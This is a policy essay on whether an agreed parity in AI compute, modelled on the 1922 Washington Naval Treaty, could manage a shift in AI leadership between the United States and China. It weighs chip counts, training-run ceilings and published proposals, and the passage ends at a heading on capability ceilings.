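# Could an agreed parity manage a shift in AI leadership between the United States and China?

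## The naval parity of 1922 and the AI balance in 2026

Codified parity is equality between two rivals in something countable, set by a binding agreement. The best-known example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, or Five-Power Treaty, in which Britain, then the world's strongest naval power, accepted the same limit on battleships as the United States. Over the next two decades the United States overtook Britain at sea, and the two countries never fought over the change.

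The United States and China are now the two leading countries in artificial intelligence, with the United States ahead on most measures. A written agreement on parity is one way they might manage a change in that order, and the 1922 naval treaty is the obvious precedent. So far, the two countries have signed nothing that caps either one's AI.

### Britain and the United States before the conference

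For about a century after the battle of Trafalgar in 1805, no other navy could seriously challenge Britain's. From 1889 British governments aimed at a fleet as strong as the next two combined. That margin became very hard to keep once the United States decided to expand its navy. In August 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured than battleships but carried the same kind of guns. President Woodrow Wilson asked for more in 1919. His plan would have added over fifty first-line vessels and taken the American fleet past the British, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a US Navy history (Somogyi and Blanton 2022). Britain was the leader in naval strength and the United States was the follower, and both governments could see a shift in leadership coming.

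Neither the British nor the American public wanted to pay for the race. Much of Britain's building before 1914 had been a response to the German fleet, which its own crews scuttled at Scapa Flow in June 1919. The American economy fell into a deep recession after the war, and in 1920 voters elected Warren Harding over the candidate of Wilson's party. Somogyi and Blanton put money first among the motives that brought the victorious powers to a conference. They add that Britain worried mainly about Japan and the United States, the two countries that had kept building capital ships after the armistice. Britain's reasons for accepting equality with the United States are more contested.

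Charles Evans Hughes, Harding's secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 by reading out what each navy should scrap. The United States would give up 15 capital ships under construction and 15 older ones, 846,000 tons in all, if Britain gave up 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000 (Michael Krepon, *Naval Treaties*, Arms Control Wonk, 2012). The 15 unfinished American ships were the whole of the 1916 programme except the *Maryland*, which was already in service. Hughes was therefore offering to give up a lead the United States did not yet have in return for Britain giving up its existing one.

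The final bargain was a little different, largely because Japan would not give up the new battleship *Mutsu*. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped more of its older ships, and the Americans finished two battleships that were already more than 90 per cent complete. Britain, with no battleships on the slipways to match them, gained the right to build two new ones. The table compares the scrapping figures from Arms Control Wonk with those in the treaty text, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

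| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapping that Hughes proposed (tons) | 846,000 | 583,000 | 449,000 |
| Scrapping in the final bargain (tons) | 771,000 | 591,000 | 415,000 |
| Capital ships kept at signing | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Tonnage kept at signing | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Ceiling on replacement tonnage | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

### The terms of the treaty

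The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it took effect on 17 August 1923. Article IV of the *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (official British print, H.M. Stationery Office, 1924) set ceilings on capital ships of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The first three figures form the 5:5:3 ratio found in textbooks, which gave Britain and the United States parity with each other and Japan three-fifths of their tonnage. An agreed ratio of this kind is a set of written shares, and parity is the special case in which the shares are equal.

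The treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. It measured ships by standard displacement, the weight of a ship complete, manned and equipped for war, but without fuel or reserve feed water. That rule applied only to ships finished after the treaty. Ships already afloat kept the ratings their own navies had given them under national systems of measurement, so the powers signed even though the opening count of 1922 had no common unit.

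The treaty also barred any new capital ship from exceeding 35,000 tons or carrying guns above 16 inches, which stopped the navies from competing to build the biggest ships within their tonnage totals. It capped total aircraft carrier tonnage in the same 5:5:3 ratio, at 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 81,000 for Japan.

The powers also agreed to a building holiday, under which they would lay down no capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921. There were exceptions for Britain's two new battleships and for France and Italy, which could each start a replacement in 1927 and another in 1929. Once the holiday ended, a navy could replace a ship twenty years after its completion. Navies had to make the ships on the scrapping list unfit for fighting within six months of the treaty's entry into force and finish disposing of them within eighteen. Each government had to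 send the others the name, dates and dimensions of any replacement, but the treaty provided for no inspectors.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked. Arms Control Wonk calls the naval holiday "a fiction" because the competition moved into heavy cruisers and submarines. That is fair for the rivalry as a whole but too strong for battleships, whose construction nearly stopped. When France deposited its ratification, it declared that the tonnage ratios did not express the relative importance of each power's maritime interests and could not be extended to other classes of ship.

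The bargain with Japan also went beyond tonnage. Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases on many of the Pacific islands that Britain, the United States and Japan held. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, judged that this freeze made American operations in the western Pacific extremely difficult and left Japan in control of East Asian waters. Japan's smaller share of tonnage thus came with a compensating advantage that the ratio did not count.

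Any party could end the treaty with two years' notice, but not before 31 December 1936. A party at war could suspend most of its obligations. If new technology or a change in circumstances upset the balance, the parties were to hold a conference. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the earliest possible date.

### Equality by replacement

The treaty at first left Britain with a larger fleet than the United States. Article IV put its ceilings on replacement tonnage, the level to which each navy could rebuild as its old ships wore out. A separate list named the ships each could keep in the meantime, which came to 580,450 tons for Britain and 500,650 for the United States, a margin of about 16 per cent. Once Britain had finished its two new battleships and scrapped four old ones, and the United States had finished two and scrapped two, the totals would be 558,950 and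 525,850 tons, a margin of about 6 per cent.

Year-by-year tables at the back of the treaty scheduled the rest. Both navies would lay down new ships from 1931, complete the first of them in 1934, and come down to fifteen ships each in 1936. Neither fleet would consist of fifteen 35,000-ton ships, exactly 525,000 tons in total, until 1942. By then the treaty might have been out of force for more than five years.

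The powers did not follow the tables. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the London treaty of 1930, in which they gave up their right to lay down replacements from 1931 to 1936. Under the same treaty Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped ships early, which brought them to fifteen, fifteen and nine. Britain and the United States therefore reached equal numbers sooner than planned, but with old fleets.

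So Britain agreed to future equality. It kept a real margin in the agreement's early years, and the American ceiling was not far above what the Americans already had. An AI agreement could likewise set equal ceilings while leaving the leader ahead for some years.

### Compute, models and the meaning of a lead

Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models, is the nearest thing in AI to battleship tonnage. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of examples. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. The same chips can usually do both. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability at the time.

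Two units recur. The size of a training run is a number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Stocks of chips come in H100-equivalents, a unit that counts different AI chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022. The two connect by simple multiplication. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A developer that runs 100,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), at a third of their top speed, gets:

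100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million × ⅓ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Half as many chips would perform the same total computation in twice the time, so a limit on chips differs from a limit on training runs.

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 every year since 2022. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. By August, figures in the trade newspaper DigiTimes implied a total of over 40 million. Liang's article there, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), reported that some sixty of the largest sites amounted to about 12 million H100s, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. The estimates do not cover quite the same thing, since some of those sites are still under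 construction. Even so, AI computing capacity is clearly growing much faster than battleship fleets did. If it doubled every seven months, a ten-year building holiday like that of 1922 would span seventeen doublings. Growth will probably not hold that pace for a decade, but a ceiling that looked generous in one year could look tight in the next.

A lead in AI is usually measured by how many months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If the American lead is seven months, the best Chinese model in July performs about as well as the best American model did the previous December.

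### The balance between the United States and China in late 2026

Finke (2026) assumes a gap of seven months in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how a treaty limiting AI might end. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month gap, from a study by Mozilla, for China's open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote at the end of November that the gap could reach nine months, pointing to American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

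A second set of estimates, given in percentages, makes the race look much closer. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

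These figures may not conflict as much as they seem to. As the best models approach a test's maximum score, the gap between first and second place shrinks, even if the follower is just as many months behind. The gap reappears on harder tests. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports on a British and American government study in July, in which Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 per cent on cyberattack skill, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Four to nine months is a fair estimate of the American lead in general ability, but the lead may well be longer for particular skills with military value.

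There is much less room for argument about who leads in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research institute that tracks the industry, finds that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The gap is widening, as the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the institute's data. The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 per cent by number, compared with that 10 per cent by performance. The average AI chip in China therefore has roughly half the performance of the average chip elsewhere. Negotiators who agreed on all these figures could still disagree about China's share by nearly a factor of two, depending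 on whether they counted chips or measured performance.

China cannot easily close that gap with its own factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Liang counts three Chinese sites among the world's top sixty. Chinese spending also looks smaller. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

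The American position also has weak points. The United States has far more data centres than China, but one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips inside them, as Stanford HAI notes. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply chain, but that advantage would give the United States little protection in a war over Taiwan. The governments that signed the 1922 treaty owned their battleships, whereas American compute belongs to companies. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

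China's total compute is more uncertain than Japan's battleship count was in 1922, because some of China's chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Trade statistics give some evidence of the smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

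China leads in electricity and manufacturing. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, shows American data centres using more electricity in 2024, at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours against an estimated 140 in China. Those figures reflect how many data centres each country runs, and are a poor guide to how many it could power. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding capacity much faster. It also accounts for over a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, against about a sixth for the United States. These are large advantages for a country that can get the chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the chance for democracies to pull ahead in AI infrastructure as a narrow window.

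In AI, the United States is roughly where Britain was in 1921, in the lead, and China is roughly where the United States was, behind but with great industrial capacity. The comparison is loose, because the United States had fifteen capital ships under construction in 1921, and everyone could see that it would overtake Britain when it finished them. China has no equivalent build-up under way. Its share of new compute is small, its chip output is a few per cent of Nvidia's, and the gap has narrowed mainly in test scores. The American lead is also much larger than Britain's, which was 16 per cent in tonnage when it signed the treaty. On Epoch's figures, the United States has acquired about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. A shift in AI leadership is possible, and China's advantage in power and factories is the best reason to think so, but there is no sign in compute that one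 has begun.

### The argument from precedent

The case for codified parity in AI requires five premises to get from the naval parity of 1922 to the claim that an agreement on equality could manage a shift in leadership between the United States and China.

1. **The 1922 treaty helped to manage the Anglo-American shift.** It is not enough that the two countries signed and then did not fight, since they might have kept the peace anyway. If the treaty made no difference, an AI agreement might still work, but 1922 would no longer be a reason to expect it.

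2. **AI has something that two governments can count and make equal.** Compute is the obvious candidate, and the difference between China's 18 per cent of chips and 10 per cent of performance gives an idea of the trouble in choosing a unit. Limits on the models themselves, or on what governments do with them, are the alternatives. Whatever the negotiators pick has to track the advantage that the two sides care about. Battleship tonnage did that well enough in 1922 and less well by the late 1930s, when aircraft carriers had begun to matter more.

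3. **The leader would concede equality.** Britain gave up a modest margin, slowly, to a follower that was about to overtake it. The United States would be giving up a sevenfold one to a follower that is not, at least for now. The two could settle on an agreed ratio with unequal shares instead, as Japan did in 1922, though China would then have to accept a written second place.

4. **An agreement between equals would last.** Britain and the United States both stayed in the naval treaty to the end; the party that walked out was the one with the smaller share. That is encouraging for parity as far as it goes, but it is one case, and the thing under the ceiling changed slowly by the standards of AI.

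5. **The conditions that helped in 1922 exist today or have substitutes.** Britain and the United States were both democracies with a good deal of trust between them. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, and it had no civilian use, so a government that scrapped one lost a weapon and saved money. The United States and China have much less trust to draw on. Their data centres hold chips that look the same from outside whatever they are computing, and those chips earn revenue. An agreement would need something to make up for each of these differences, and the substitutes would have to be good enough for both governments to stake their security on them.

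## Equal computing power

Two governments could agree on parity in compute and mean different things by it. Under equal holdings, both countries would have the same amount of compute at the same time. Under equal ceilings, both would face the same limit, even if one or both were far below it. Under equal results, both would get the same use out of their compute, such as equally capable models.

The Washington treaty set equal ceilings for Britain and the United States and let their holdings converge later, but it did not guarantee equal results in battle.

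### Holdings, ceilings and results

A common ceiling can bind one country long before it binds the other. If the world total is 40 million H100-equivalents, roughly the figure for August 2026, Epoch AI's shares would give the United States about 29 million and China about 4 million. If the two countries agreed to a ceiling of 40 million each and both kept growing at the world's present rate, doubling every seven months, the United States would reach the ceiling in a little over three months and China in about 23. The agreement would therefore hold back only the United States for about 20 months.

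*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on monitoring methods, imagines an extreme case. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, at a time when the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to race far ahead, and threatens war. The two governments agree that China will check that American development is going slowly. There is little monitoring of China, because it has too little compute to matter. China might also get older American models or a share of the economic gains. The scenario is set in early 2026, which passed without any such crisis, but its premise about who would bear the monitoring is sound, because any rule on compute falls mostly on the country that has the compute.

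Equal holdings would not guarantee equal results either. An H100-equivalent reflects how many operations a chip can perform, but not how fast the chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, and both affect how much of its top speed a training run reaches. The table compares two invented countries with identical holdings. Country A has better memory and networking, its researchers have found ways to train the same model with fewer operations, and its companies use more of their chips for research and fewer for serving customers.

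| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute held (million H100-equivalents) | 10 | 10 |
| Share used for research and training | 50% | 25% |
| Share of top speed reached in training | 40% | 30% |
| Software efficiency (Country B = 1) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Effective research compute (million H100-equivalents) | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Compute left for customers (million H100-equivalents) | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The second-to-last row is the product of the four rows above it. No single difference is larger than a factor of two, but together they give Country A four times as much effective research compute, even though an inspector who counted the chips in both countries would report parity. At a doubling every seven months, a fourfold lead equals about 14 months of growth. Country B can serve 50% more customers than Country A.

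A treaty could hardly promise equal results directly. Governments learn what a training run has produced only after it ends, and the side with weaker software could always ask for more chips to compensate. Both sides can at least specify limits on chip holdings in advance.

### Plan A's chips and shares

The most concrete published proposal for dividing compute between the two countries is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), usually called Plan A, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. It is written as a year-by-year story but is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at everything, and delay its arrival until 2040. AI companies make their research public, dozens of them catch up with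 the frontier, and each government keeps the means to destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks down.

The chip rules come first. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, describes how they would work. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Few companies design advanced AI chips (most obviously Nvidia and Huawei) and few factories can make them, so the governments can order them to ship only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. The governments then find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and many of the rest can be traced through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Finally, all the chips go to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can visit.

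The missing 1.5 per cent would be 600,000 H100-equivalents out of 40 million, close to Epoch AI's middle estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The project calculates that a secret programme of that size would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan is not meant to last much longer than that.

Plan A lets the number of chips keep growing. According to its supplement on compute, as quoted in Forethought's critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. Forethought calculates that this is a 100-fold increase by 2033 and another 100-fold increase by 2040.

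The national shares in that critique are the closest thing in the current debate to the tonnage ratios of 1922. Forethought reports that in 2040 the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. Before the deal, the shares are 80, 8 and 12 per cent. The table compares these figures with the American and Japanese shares of the five powers' battleship ceilings.

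| | United States | China or Japan | All others | China or Japan relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Plan A, 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 57% |
| Washington treaty ceilings | 31% | 18% | 51% | 60% |

A split of 35 to 20 is the same as 5 to 2.9, so China would get slightly less than the 5 to 3 that Japan got in the 1922 naval treaty. Like the treaty, the split would set an agreed ratio well short of parity.

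Astral Codex Ten nonetheless calls the deal an "enforced tie", which is roughly right for companies. Its post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that every company works under the same compute ceiling. Since research is public, any company with the same compute could train a comparable model. The AI Futures Project expects that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter as much compute as the largest. Plan A sets equal ceilings for companies but gives countries unequal shares of compute, so an American company and a Chinese one might train equally good models, but the United States could run nearly twice as many copies of them.

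The United States' share of the world's chips would fall, but it would not have to give up any chips. If the world's stock grows 10,000-fold while the American share falls from 80 to 35 per cent, American holdings grow more than 4,000-fold and China's grow 25,000-fold. Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of the other's reach, in amounts that match its holdings before the deal. If the deal collapsed and each side destroyed the other's data centres, the ratio of American to Chinese chips would return to ten to one. Forethought points out that China would keep the published algorithms, and probably the newest chip technology, so the United States could not recover its whole lead.

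Other forecasts give China a larger share of the world's compute. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, written for an earlier scenario, had it steady at about 12 per cent until the end of 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at 11 per cent now and about 15 per cent by 2031, when the United States would have a little under 70. Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts of electricity, which favours a country with less efficient chips. If Chinese chips did half as much work per watt as everyone else's, 15 per cent of the power would be about 8 per cent of the performance, the same as Forethought's figure. Negotiators would then start from a gap of under five to one if they counted power, or about ten to one if they counted performance.

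### From a tenfold gap to equality

If the two governments wanted real parity and the United States started with ten times China's computing power, it could scrap chips, stop buying them while China built up, or sell China the chips to catch up.

Scrapping chips would be the quickest way to reach parity and by far the most painful. The United States would have to destroy nine-tenths of its compute. Under Hughes's programme of 1921, the American navy gave up only about 60 per cent of its capital-ship tonnage, counting ships still under construction. Epoch AI estimates a narrower gap, but closing it this way would still mean destroying some 25 million H100-equivalents. At Astral Codex Ten's price of $40,000 per H100, the bill would be as much as $1 trillion, though newer chips provide the same performance for less. The chips' owners would also lose revenue, whereas governments saved money by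 scrapping battleships.

If the United States stopped buying instead, China would have to double its holdings 3.3 times to catch up, since 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. At one doubling every six months that takes 20 months, and at Emberson's seven months it takes 23. Both figures assume that the American stock stands completely still. If it merely grew more slowly, the time would be:

months to equality = log₂(size of the gap) ÷ (1/F − 1/L)

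where F and L are the follower's and the leader's doubling times in months. With China doubling every seven months and the United States every fourteen, a tenfold gap takes about 46 months to close, nearly a full presidential term.

China could not double that fast on its own. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold in a year from the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford's index, it would gain about 39 million. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so even if Nvidia made all of them, Huawei would make fewer than 1.6 million. China needs some 25 million more just to reach the present American level. To get there in 20 months, it would have to make AI chips at more than nine times Huawei's rate. Other Chinese firms also make AI chips, and all of them will expand, but the gap is very large. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James,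 2026) reports that Beijing wants 80 per cent of the chips in the new grid to be Chinese, with a target date of 2028, and that the country's limited chip output may hinder this.

That leaves selling, which had no equivalent in the 1922 treaty. It could bring the two countries surprisingly close to parity within two years, because AI compute grows so fast that most of what will exist by then has yet to be made. Suppose the world's stock grows from 40 million to 400 million H100-equivalents over 23 months, in line with the present trend, while other countries take 18 per cent of the new chips, the same as their share now, and the United States and China split the rest evenly. The United States would end up with about 176 million and China with about 152 million. The American margin would be 16 per cent, the same as Britain's margin over the United States in the tonnage they kept in 1922.

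Neither country would scrap anything, and American chipmakers would make a great deal of money. But the United States would have 176 million H100-equivalents instead of the 288 million that its present share would bring, and it would be strengthening its main rival in the technology that both governments worry about most. American policy on selling chips to China has been inconsistent. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, a licensing requirement on the H20, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, left the company with a multibillion-dollar inventory charge. Then in January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules to accompany a plan to sell some chips to China and withhold others. The sales in this example would be many times larger, and Washington would probably want some way to switch the chips off.

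### Whether AI has an equivalent of tonnage

In *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the two countries should talk about AI but sign nothing, because AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage" that a treaty could count. It argues that the number of parameters in a model, the internal values that training adjusts, is a poor guide to what the model can do. It adds that an AI research programme that keeps to a treaty looks just like one that breaks it.

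Both points are about models and research, and one reply is to count chips instead. Chips are physical objects, a handful of companies make the ones that matter, and training a frontier model takes an enormous number of them. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise Plan A, estimate that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. Astral Codex Ten compares the plan's rules for factories, buyers and data centres with the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. The January 2026 export rules already require chipmakers to send chips to an independent laboratory, which checks that they are no faster than the maker has reported.

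Ordinary devices could in principle be used to get round the count. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. Leaving consumer hardware out of the count therefore looks safe for now, though Plan A flags the risk if production of consumer devices doubles.

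The treaty would still need to set a unit of computing power and specify which types of chip it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, notes that a threshold could be in total operations (FLOP), speed (FLOP per second) or total processing performance, a measure from American export rules that also accounts for the precision of the chip's arithmetic. The survey deals only with specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors could be used to break an agreement. The powers that signed the 1922 naval treaty also had to decide which ships to count, and they drew the line at 10,000 tons.

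R Street has a stronger case on the word "correlates". A useful unit has to be countable, but it also has to track what governments care about, and compute does that only moderately well. A sevenfold gap in compute is about 2.8 doublings, or 20 months of growth, yet the best Chinese models are only four to nine months behind the American ones. Estimating the gap between the models from chips alone would therefore overstate it by a factor of two or more. Chinese companies can also learn from published research, train on the outputs of American models and write more efficient software.

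Compute is a better guide to how much AI a country can use than to how good its best model is. If two countries have the same model but one has seven times as many chips, that country can run seven times as many copies to write software, look for security holes or do research on the next model. This advantage is much like one in tonnage, and it matters more as models do more of the work by themselves. R Street's objection therefore weakens Premise 2 but doesn't refute it. Two governments can count compute and make it equal, which would even out the scale of their AI work more reliably than its quality.

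### Competition outside the cap

R Street also complains that the naval treaty "merely reorganized the competition", which is a fair description for cruisers. The Washington treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so all five navies were soon building ships of the maximum size, which became known as treaty cruisers. Britain and the United States tried to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed. Britain wanted many small ones to guard its trade routes, and the United States wanted fewer, bigger ones.

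The United States and Britain settled their cruiser dispute in the London treaty of 1930 by giving each side more of the type it preferred. The United States could have 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers to Britain's 146,800, and Britain could have 192,200 tons of light cruisers to the Americans' 143,500. The totals were within 5 per cent of each other. Parity was possible in the new category too, but it took eight years and a failed conference, and by then both navies had built or started the ships in question. At its present pace, AI compute would double almost fourteen times in eight years.

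Algorithms are the closest AI equivalent of the cruiser, but they are a much better substitute for the computing power the treaty would cap. Cruisers could not replace battleships in the line of battle, however many a navy built. A training method that halves the number of operations needed for a given model is as useful, for that model, as doubling the number of chips. Inspectors who count chips would not detect the improvement.

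American export controls give some idea of what to expect, since they amount to a ceiling on China's chips, though one it never agreed to. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers responded with hardware that stays within the rules, models that need less compute and better-optimised software. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds them racing along "other axes of progress", but attributes this partly to Beijing's own policy priorities, not just the controls. The controls are also an imperfect test because they limit only China, which has a strong incentive to get round them. Under an agreed ceiling, both countries would have the same incentive to improve their algorithms, and the Americans have more frontier researchers, with more compute to test ideas on.

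A country at its ceiling could also move chips between uses. In the invented example above, Country B could double its research compute without acquiring any chips by taking a third of its customers' capacity. An equal ceiling on holdings would not limit this reserve of customer capacity, which would be larger in the country with the larger commercial AI industry.

Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, so each company gains less from finding a better one. An international consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Forethought objects that the banned methods would accumulate in public. A government that broke the deal could then use them all at once, on a stock of chips that the plan had allowed to grow a hundredfold by 2033.

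Forethought's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. It concedes that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that larger models may be easier to make safe than more intricate ones. Its main argument is that governments could allow more chips later, but if they built the chips first, they would have to destroy very valuable data centres to reverse the decision.

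That argument has some merit on safety grounds, but it conflicts with parity. A ban on new chips at the start of the deal would fix the gap between the United States and China at ten to one, so China would be agreeing to stay at 8 per cent. They could then reach equality only if the United States scrapped nine-tenths of its compute. Forethought says it would prefer versions of the plan that do more to keep the present balance between the two countries.

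## Equal limits on models and on their use

The United States and China could set equal limits on what each side does with its chips, rather than on how many it has. Chips are fairly easy to count, but they are only a moderate guide to how good a country's models are. A limit on the models themselves, or on their use, might come closer to what the two sides care about.

### A ceiling on training runs

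*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

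The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities. This limit makes sense given the thresholds, because sixteen H100s running at a third of their top speed need about 22 days to perform 10²² operations and about six years to perform 10²⁴.

The ceiling is low by today's standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model.

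With a ceiling this low, the gap in compute would not affect the size of any one training run. Running at a third of top speed, China's 4 million or so H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 13 minutes, and the American stock could do it in under two. No real run could use so many chips at once, but either country could reach the ceiling with a tiny fraction of what it has. The United States could still run seven times as many experiments and copies of its models.

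Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The loss would be gradual, because the ban covers only new training. Companies could still run their existing models, so the United States would keep better ones for some time, much as Britain kept its extra battleships after 1922.

A fixed ceiling doesn't hold capability fixed, though. Researchers keep finding better data and better training methods, so the best model that anyone can train with 10²⁴ FLOP improves every year. Finke expects progress to continue even under a ceiling well below common practice. Suppose, for illustration, that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. After *t* years, a run at the ceiling would then be worth:

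10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP with the methods of the starting year

It would match a run four times as large, the scale of DeepSeek-R1, after about 15 months, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over four years.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has given some evidence of how much methods have improved. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier. A ceiling a hundred times the institute's would therefore have stopped few of the 2026 models.

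Negotiators could lower the ceiling every year to compensate, but only for a few years. At a threefold improvement a year, it would fall to 10²² FLOP in about four years, and sixteen unmonitored chips can do that much computation in three weeks. Scher and colleagues instead pair the ceiling with a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence, which inspectors would enforce partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Finke considers raising the ceiling, with both countries agreeing on the conditions for each increase. The limits stay equal whether the ceiling rises or falls, because the same number applies to both countries, but each year that number becomes a poorer guide to what either can build.

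### A ceiling on capability

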